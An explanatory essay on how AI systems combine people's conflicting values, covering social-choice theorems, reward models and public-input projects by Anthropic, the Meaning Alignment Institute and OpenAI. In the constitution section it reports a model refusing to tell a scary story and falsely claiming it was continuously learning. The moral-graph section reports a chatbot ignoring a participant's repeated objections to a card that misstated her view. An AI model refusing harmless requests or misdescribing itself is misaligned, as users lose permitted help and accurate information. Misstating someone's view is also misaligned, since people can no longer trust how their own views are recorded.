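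A designer can also respect autonomy without deciding which of a user's values matters most. The chatbot could tell Anna that staying in her job makes sense if time with her father and a steady income come first, and that the new job is worth the risk if she would regret never having tried it. She would then see which values each answer depends on. But Anna's brother may have his own view of who should look after their father, so a profile of Anna's values is not enough to decide what the family should do.

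## Combining conflicting values into one decision

Anna and her brother can each choose a job by their own priorities, but their father can have only one care arrangement. When people disagree and only one outcome is possible, someone needs a rule to combine their views into one result. This is aggregation, the last of the three decisions that Baum says designers must make. Two sensible rules can give opposite results from the same answers.

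Suppose a company is considering shortening its chatbot's replies. Of every 100 users, 60 would save a little time, a gain of 1 point each. The other 40 would miss explanations they rely on, a loss of 3 points each.

- Under majority rule, the company shortens the replies, by 60 votes to 40.
- Adding up the gains and losses gives 60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60, so the company leaves the replies alone.
- A rule that protects the worst-off compares the people who do worst under each option. They lose 3 points if the replies get shorter and nothing otherwise, so the company again leaves the replies alone.

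The last two rules can also lead to different decisions. If 60 users gained 3 points and 40 lost 1, the total would rise by 140 points, but the worst-off would still lose.

Nobody disputes the numbers, so a better survey would not show which rule to use. The rules differ over whether small benefits to many people can justify larger losses to fewer, which is a moral question. Adding up ratings also requires people to use the scale in the same way. Otherwise, Anna's brother, who rarely gives a rating above 4, would have less influence than a neighbour who feels no more strongly but tends to give extreme ratings.

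### Majorities that go round in a circle

With three options, majority rule may not produce a winner at all. Suppose Anna's father could move in with her, have a paid carer or go into a care home, and three relatives rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Moving in | Carer | Care home |
| Her brother | Carer | Care home | Moving in |
| Their aunt | Care home | Moving in | Carer |

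Two of the three prefer moving in over a carer, two prefer a carer over a care home, and two prefer a care home over moving in. Whatever they choose, two of them would rather have another option. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome. Three equally large groups of users with these rankings would produce the same cycle.

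The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a result whatever rankings people submit.
- The result is a consistent order, so if it places X above Y and Y above Z, it also places X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the result places X above Y.
- The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.
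- No single person's ranking always determines the result.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training with human feedback and concludes that a rule with the other properties must give all the power to one rater. This is correct, but a designer can avoid that result by giving up a different condition, and many voting rules give up the fourth. Majority rule meets every condition when there are only two options. It also produces no circles when opinions fall along one line, as they might if each user has a favourite length of reply and likes other lengths less the further they are from it.

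The theorem also applies only when people submit rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists other things they can submit, such as grades, or approval of as many options as they like. Ratings on a scale can avoid the theorem if one person's points are comparable with another's, which was the difficulty with Anna's brother. Using a rule that picks only a winner instead of producing a full ranking does not help, because a similar theorem applies to such rules.

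*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also discusses a theorem about private choices by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose Anna and her brother inherit a scandalous diary that only one of them can read. Her brother would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Anna read it. Anna would most like him to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether to read it themselves, he doesn't and she does, although both would have preferred that he read it. Sen proved that no rule can always give at least two people a private choice and also always follow unanimous preferences. Giving users control over their own settings may therefore sometimes lead to a result that everyone likes less than an alternative.

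### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train one reward model on comparisons from many raters are using a voting rule, even if they don't intend to. Suppose 51 raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. The developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair and fit the Bradley–Terry model from the first section.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first reply | Share that the fitted model predicts |
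|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority puts A first, so A beats each of its rivals. But B gets the highest score because it wins 74.5% of its comparisons on average, compared with 51% for A and 24.5% for C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in general, a model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies in the same order as a Borda count, given enough data and if every pair is equally likely to be compared. In an election with three candidates, a Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Here A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49, in the same proportions as their average wins.

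The result follows because the program adjusts the scores until each reply's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. For B, the model predicts a 67% win rate against A and 82% against C, while raters preferred B 49% and 100% of the time. Both pairs add up to 149. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given rival, so ranking the replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by average wins.

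B may well be the fairer choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. However, B wins only because the developers included C. Without C, A would have won by 51 to 49. This violates Arrow's fourth condition, and it means that the weak replies developers happen to include can determine which good reply wins.

A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 of 100 users lose 1 point of benefit if a reply mentions the grant, and 20 gain 10. Mentioning it produces a total gain of 120, but training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If the 20 gained only 2 points each, mentioning it would produce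 a total loss of 40, but the users would make the same choices. No method can distinguish these cases using comparisons alone, so a developer who wants to maximise total benefit has to collect other evidence of how much users gain or lose.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 51 who favour A pretend to like the compromise, B, least and rank the replies A, C, B, the average wins become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so A wins.

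As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested it on data in which some comparisons favoured the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers instead judged each reply by the bottom of its estimated range, this figure fell to 13.4% for the best version. That version picked the more helpful reply to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Judging a reply by its lowest plausible score is close to protecting the worst-off, so the developer has again chosen a moral rule.

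### A vote among models of voters

The system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* makes the combining explicit. It uses the Moral Machine data and works in four steps:

1. The researchers collect choices between crashes, in this case about 18.3 million from 1.3 million people.
2. For each person, a program estimates a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls or doctors a crash would kill.
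3. The program averages the weights over everybody, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. In a new emergency, the car scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the highest. It does this only if it cannot avoid the crash and the law does not settle what to do.

The researchers proved that the choice of voting rule makes no difference in the last step. The outcome with the highest score is a winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The proof applies to the summary, which describes the whole public by one set of weights with random variation around it. Averaging has already removed the opposing groups that could have produced different winners under different rules, so the moral choice is now made in step 3 instead of through the voting rule.

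To check what averaging loses, the researchers compared the summary's choices with a Borda count over a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This agreement is impressive, but it does not show that the individual models were right. The average user had made only 14 choices, and in a simulation with just 10 features, models learned from 30 choices per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. The researchers expect most errors to cancel out over many people, which is plausible for random errors but not for shared ones. They also helped build a similar system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who know the work.

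### What averaging does to a minority

If 70 people give a feature a weight of +1 and 30 give it −1, the average is +0.4, and the majority wins every dispute about that feature. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens when there are several features and the two groups agree on some cases. They treat each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle φ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority's share of the population is α, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle ψ, where

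tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ),

and the minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |
| All | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when it disagrees most. It would do even worse if people voted on each case separately, because a united majority of 70% would then win every dispute.

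People may also misstate their weights to move the average toward what they want. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate enough to bring the average back to its own view, whatever the minority answers. Whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. The model is deliberately simple, with two groups and no disagreement within either. Moral Machine users also had little reason to answer strategically, because no car was going to follow their answers. They would have more reason if manufacturers announced that cars would follow the answers.

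Taking the median weight for each feature instead of the average removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and following that person's weights lets a 30% minority win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance in important decisions, and a random draw would be hard to explain to a victim's family.

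Reward models raise the same concern. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes how a single reward model can reflect only the preferences of the larger group of raters. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that standard training methods do not represent groups of raters in proportion to their size.

### Different raters, different winner

If a rule for combining values takes into account how many people hold each one, the result depends on who takes part. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset built to investigate this, which Yao and colleagues used to study users' reasons. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies on a slider. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked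 seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a good deal.

Kirk and colleagues then let random groups of Americans pick one model for everybody and checked how other Americans had rated it. Groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the population than groups of 100 from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white people appeared to make better choices for the population on average, but those choices left non-white people worse off. A company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model, when shown alongside three others, was the favourite only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

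More recent models show similar differences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Americans aged 18 to 34 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first. Among people aged 55 and over, Magistral came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. These differences may reflect style more than values. Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie when judging the models' trustworthiness, ethics and safety, but only 10% when choosing an overall winner.

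*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found a larger split between languages. The researchers analysed about 89,000 votes in 116 languages from Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Grok 4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last among users of Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair of models. A 64 to 36 split is enough to cancel 72% of a pair's votes, and it could occur if everyone had the same weak preference, so the figure does not necessarily show deep conflict.

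Moondra and colleagues suggest replacing the single ranking with several. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for one global ranking. However, a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well, so a sharply defined ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote. The differences between languages are better evidence of real disagreement than the coverage figure.

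### Systems that need not give one answer

Some decisions do not require a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a system to reflect disagreement. The first is named after the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

| Form of pluralism | What the system does | Decisions for which it is unavailable |
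|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Those that need one action, such as steering a car, or a very short reply |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint that the user selects | Those that bind people with different viewpoints, such as who gets a kidney |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do | Those where like cases need like treatment, such as loans |

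The Overton form suits Anna's question about her father. A chatbot can explain what speaks for each arrangement and leave the choice to the family. But its list may omit views that people support or include views that nobody supports, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends two measures. Coverage is the share of the views people support that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people support. If people support four views and the model presents five, including three of those four, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. A model that listed every imaginable view would have full coverage but low validity. Even a view that people support may rest on poor evidence, and presenting it as equal to the others creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language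 models are poor at this.

Developers can train a model to present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports doing this with a single small model, whereas an earlier method had to combine the outputs of several models.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steering includes the use of value profiles, which the previous section described. A user can also ask for a school of thought, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian view. Neither kind of steering settles a decision that binds several people.

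Matching the spread of opinion is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to give advice. If 70% of people favour a care home and 30% do not, chance would decide which view each user got. If 5% held a cruel view, one reply in twenty would express it, unless the developer first ruled out unreasonable answers. For a decision about other people, matching the spread amounts to picking a person at random and following their view. That may be acceptable when two patients have almost equal claims to a kidney, but not when one would clearly benefit far more.

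For decisions like these, designers have to choose a rule for combining values or look for an outcome that opposing groups can accept, as some public consultations do. Even where a system can reflect several views, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints users may select and whose opinions the system should match. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training models on diverse preferences, does not recommend steering models towards any and all of them.

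## Turning public judgements into rules for AI systems

Most people would agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but those values don't determine what it should say about the ending of Anna's short story. Before developers can train a model on the public's views, someone has to turn people's answers into criteria precise enough for judging a reply. Three projects have tried this. Anthropic had people vote on rules, the Meaning Alignment Institute interviewed them about what they pay attention to, and OpenAI asked them to rank replies.

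### Voting on a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited members of the American public to write a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not balance it by race because the survey company did not track it.

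Huang and colleagues also invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. They expected little bias from this, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never read about it or discuss it, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in technology.

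The participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and could add their own after 30 votes. Altogether they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some AI systems can now send emails, so the same statement would be worth putting to a vote today.

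A program then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, which is more than the number of participants.) The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

Suppose two statements each have 86% support overall. If 86% of each group agrees with the first, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees with the second but only 60% of the smaller group does, it scores 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution.

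*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. Although a bare majority is not enough, because the smaller group can block a statement it strongly opposes, the score protects only groups that the program finds in the votes. If blind participants voted like everyone else on most statements, the program would split them between the two groups, and they could be outvoted in both on the one rule that mattered to them.

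Huang and colleagues set the cut-off mainly to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, rather than to reflect how much agreement a rule ought to have. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the two documents to be similar so that the training method would work on both. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, a public statement would have needed more support to become a rule.

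Most statements divided people very little. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points, as when 85% agree and 10% disagree. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that people share a view of how chatbots should behave. They may, but people also agree more easily on vague statements. One rule in the final constitution is to choose the response "that has the most good qualities". A statement that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty first both failed because the groups disagreed about them, so the constitution gives no guidance on that conflict.

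### From statements to principles

Three researchers merged statements that expressed the same idea, so that an idea submitted by several people would not count for more. They then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution has 75 principles. At least nine of the researchers' own 21 statements remain in it, alone or merged with others, although Huang and colleagues thought these probably made no material difference.

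The researchers tried to change the statements as little as possible, but rewriting them as principles could weaken them. One statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. Under the resulting principle, the model should choose the response least likely to break this rule, so it can still choose a dubious response if the other is worse.

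Every principle also had equal weight, so the one about being convenient counted as much as the one about not endorsing torture. Some principles conflict, such as one that favours replies that go along with the user's questions "without filter" and another that rules out advice on breaking the law. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that people will need to provide much more guidance on them.

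### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models by the method from the first section, in which a model uses written principles to judge and revise replies. They used the same data and settings for both, but gave one the public's constitution and the other Anthropic's. The two documents share about half their ideas. The public's constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

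| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of general knowledge answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness score from human raters | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher |

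The last two scores from raters use the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters had only a slight preference. The direction of that preference is also uncertain, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the published table.

The most encouraging finding comes from a test of bias, which asks questions that a short text does not settle and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The answers from the public's model matched Americans' political opinions less closely, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion.

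Some individual replies reveal more than the scores. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution said it had no view, while the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story, probably because one of its principles favours the response that is "least scary". People who voted for that principle may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories. The public's model also claimed it was continuously learning, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes, whereas the other model correctly said that its responses did not change with new experiences. Two researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples do not show how common such replies were.

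None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

Anthropic has since changed the kind of document it uses. Its 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights (Fortune, 2026). In the January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company mostly explains its reasoning and asks the model to use judgement. The credits list the authors, several Claude models, Anthropic staff and external reviewers, but do not mention a public vote. Willison (2026) counted 15 external contributors, two of them Catholic clergy.

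Anthropic also said it hoped an outside community would criticise such documents, according to the Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*. Lawfare points out that it is not yet clear whether outsiders will have any real authority to amend the text. Asking experts to comment may well improve a constitution, but the experts have less control than the 2023 participants, whose votes decided which statements went in.

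### Interviews about what people attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that statements like those in Polis are too vague to guide a model, because two people can agree with the same statement and mean different things by it. The researchers instead try to record what people pay attention to when they make choices.

Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend. You check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues count only intimacy as a value here, because being open is just a practical requirement. They use the word more narrowly than Schwartz does. For them, a value is a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and the person considers that attention part of living well.

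They write each value on a card. What people call honesty can appear on several cards. "Epistemic Humility" covers the strength of the evidence and the limits of one's understanding. "Honest Exchange" includes phrasing things precisely to avoid misunderstanding. If a chatbot used the first card for Anna's story, it might admit that other readers could like the ending. If it used the second, it might make clear that it was criticising the ending and not her talent.

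The researchers recruited 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and someone wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol. The process took a median of 15 minutes:

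1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answers with a slogan, it asks about a choice she has made, or about someone she admires, to find out what she or that person paid attention to.
2. The chatbot writes a card, which the participant can ask it to change. About 97% of participants reached this point.
3. A program looks for an earlier card with the same content. If it finds one, it shows the participant that card and asks how well it represents her.
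4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who used to choose by one card and now choose by another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old card to the new one, labelled with the context in which it applies.

Klingefjord and colleagues call the cards and arrows together a moral graph. One card is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the wiser card no longer needs the other, either because the wiser card gets closer to what mattered all along or because it balances that with something else. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

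The researchers use PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the best card for a context. A card gains points when people judge it wiser than another card, and more points if the other card has a high score. Suppose 40 people judge card A wiser than card B, 10 judge card D wiser than card A, and nobody disagrees. PageRank ranks D first, even though A has more votes, because D was judged wiser than a card with a high score.

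This can help the few people who know most about a subject, but it assumes that the 40 would also accept D over B. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for one step and needs more testing.

### How good the evidence for the moral graph is

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position when they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, and the moral graph got better ratings on every question they compared. However, the moral graph participants had just spent several minutes talking to a chatbot about their own lives. They may have given high ratings because the chatbot asked about them, regardless of what they thought of the graph.

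Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the process would surface expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They used GPT-4 to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The card these participants produced most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top as more votes came in, although it would have slipped slightly under a simple vote count. This is suggestive, but only 22% of the 60 conversations led to that card, and the others led to 19 different cards.

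Participants endorsed cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers present this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, but many cards may be general enough to suit almost any question. That would undermine the claim that the cards give more precise guidance than a list of principles.

The use of stories is the weakest step. In one, a person who believed in discipline ends up exhausted, then learns that curiosity works better. GPT-4 could as easily have written about someone who followed every interest, finished nothing and learned the worth of discipline. A participant who read only the first story might well agree that the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story could sway participants and that they do not know by how much. They could find out by showing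 the reverse story to a second group. If most people in both groups agreed that the person became wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

The interviews can also distort what people mean. One participant began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot asked about her own life and wrote on a card that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their beliefs would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, although the graph was meant to provide values for a model that everyone would use. She repeated her objection twice, but the chatbot thanked her and ended the conversation without changing the card.

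A designer may have good reason to reject her restriction, since a public chatbot cannot treat one religion as true and the rest as false. But the designer should then record her view and the project's decision to overrule it, because presenting the broader card as hers makes the public look more tolerant than it is.

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. They propose identifying each message's context, finding the best card for it and rating replies by how well they follow that card. They also demonstrated giving cards to GPT-4 as instructions. The demonstration shows that a model can use the cards, but not that users would prefer the result.

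### Fuller models of value

The three researchers behind the moral graph made it part of a larger programme in *Full-Stack Alignment*, written with many co-authors (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025). They argue that fitting an AI system to its owner's intentions is not enough if the owner's goals are bad for others. For example, a company may want people to keep scrolling, and a system that serves the company perfectly will help it exploit them. Edelman and colleagues therefore want developers to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

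Edelman and colleagues distinguish three ways to describe values. Preferences record what people choose but not why, so they don't separate a habit of scrolling through the night from a considered wish. Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's behaviour specification, can include reasons, but any text can count as a principle, so values may be mixed with slogans. "Thick" models of value would restrict what counts as a value and record how values relate to one another and to a person's reasons. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. The cards of the moral graph are one example. If a user asked a system built on such a model about her health, it might find out that she wanted vitality and joy, and not simply the longest possible life.

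Recording people's reasons is useful because they can make the same choice on different grounds, as with the heavy drinker in the kidney survey. But somebody must still decide which concerns count as values. Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to clean up preferences for depending on outside judgements about what is good for people, but their own approach seems to need such judgements too, to separate values from fads and addictions. They suggest relying on what most people would recognise as a value, which may not help someone with unusual but serious commitments. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

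### Ranking replies for OpenAI

OpenAI supported the work on the moral graph, but its own survey used a simpler task. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's behaviour specification, with the views of about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50, and about a third lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language.

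Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best reply. Each prompt came with four replies, three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of opinions and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, gave their reasons, and wrote criteria for a good reply, all without reading the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, guessing would give 50% agreement. Each prompt's four replies make six pairs, so the typical participant would have disagreed with the model on roughly one pair per prompt.

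Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Public opinion is generally divided on much the same subjects, so agreement could be much lower than the 80% average where a rule matters most.

The 80% agreement also depends on the model that applied the document. Developers had trained it on data about human preferences, so it may rank replies as people do partly because of that training. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. One way to measure the effect would be to have the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, we could learn little about the document from that figure.

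### From disagreements to changes

OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people wanted a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read every answer if the survey grew much larger.

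Staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, says that the adopted updates concerned political content. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, including whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably identify a user's intent. OpenAI mentions political persuasion as one such concern. It also notes that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

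These are fair reasons for not following a ranking automatically. Preferring a persuasive political speech to a dull one doesn't mean approving of a million speeches, each tailored to a different voter. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked whether it changed their minds. Without that step, nobody knows whether the reviewers corrected a misunderstanding or overruled a considered judgement.

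Public input was also less likely to change some parts of the Model Spec than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. In the 2025 survey report, the company said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in this order. The survey could therefore affect the usual tone or content of a reply more easily than the limits on what anyone may ask for.

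By March 2026, the Model Spec had rules for autonomous agents and users under 18. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024, but it groups the survey with feedback forms and published criticism, so its account does not show how much the survey contributed. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final updates. OpenAI also says the document's main readers are people, whereas Anthropic wrote its current constitution mainly for Claude. A document written for people should be easier to consult the public on, even if few would read all of it.

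OpenAI is candid about other weaknesses of its survey. The sample was small for a global product, and the company's choice of prompts shaped the answers. Participants did not weigh one principle against another. The company looked for preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements between participants for later research. It also concedes that an automated process may not give the result enough legitimacy, because people find it hard to follow. (Whether public input confers legitimacy at all is a further question.)

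### Who held control

| Question | Anthropic's vote | Moral graph | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | Researchers asked for rules and supplied 21 examples; participants wrote the others | Researchers chose three user questions; GPT-4 chose the follow-up questions | OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies |
| Who interpreted the answers? | Researchers removed, merged and reworded statements | GPT-4 wrote and matched the cards and wrote the stories | A researcher and reasoning models proposed changes |
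| Who could refuse the result? | Researchers could remove a statement, and Anthropic decided what to do with the model | Any developer, since none had agreed to use the graph | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Did participants check the final text? | They voted on statements before the editing | They checked their own card and its position, but not the whole graph | No |

Participants in Anthropic's vote had the most say over the subjects, because they could raise ones the researchers had not thought of. Participants in OpenAI's survey had the least, but they judged actual replies, which makes it easier to foresee what a rule would do. The moral graph gave people the best opportunity to correct a misunderstanding, though the Christian participant's objections show that asking for a correction is of little use if nobody makes it.

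Published data can partly make up for a lack of control. Huang and colleagues released their votes and the code they used to select statements, so outsiders can change the cut-off or the number of groups and see which rules are still selected. OpenAI also released its participants' answers, which outsiders can use to check whether people supported a proposed change, but not to repeat the internal review in which OpenAI decided whether to adopt it.

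All three projects could have consulted their participants again before finishing. OpenAI says it could only know whether it had understood people correctly by asking them about the proposed change and its effects on the model. A few hundred participants would be enough for this. They could read each rule next to two or three replies it would produce, including an awkward one. For example, someone who had voted for a chatbot that is not scary could see it refuse to tell a ghost story and say whether that was what she meant.

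## Whether widely held values are a reason to build them in

Suppose a company went back to its participants and showed them each rule with the awkward replies it would produce, and they said that this was what they wanted. The company would then know what the public values in a chatbot about as well as anyone can, but it would still need a reason to build those values in.

The usual argument is short:

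- Most people in this group hold value V.
- Therefore, an AI system that acts among them should honour V.

The fact that most people hold a value does not show that it should be built into an AI. Suppose most people in a town think that landlords should turn away tenants of another religion. Even if a careful survey put this beyond doubt, it would still be wrong for a letting agency's chatbot to turn those tenants away. Neuman (2026) similarly argues in *Justice After Identity* that strong public support does not make discriminatory policies just.

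The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. A survey can establish that most people hold a value, but not that an AI system ought to honour it. A larger sample or a better questionnaire makes the first claim more certain without supporting the second. The argument also needs the premise that if most people hold a value, that is a reason for an AI system to honour it, though other reasons can outweigh it. There are at least four ways to defend this premise.

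### Popularity as evidence of what is right

One defence is that if most people think something is wrong, it probably is. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that seems to support this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and people vote independently, each with the same chance of being right. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that chance is even slightly above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is slightly below.

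| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | The same if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
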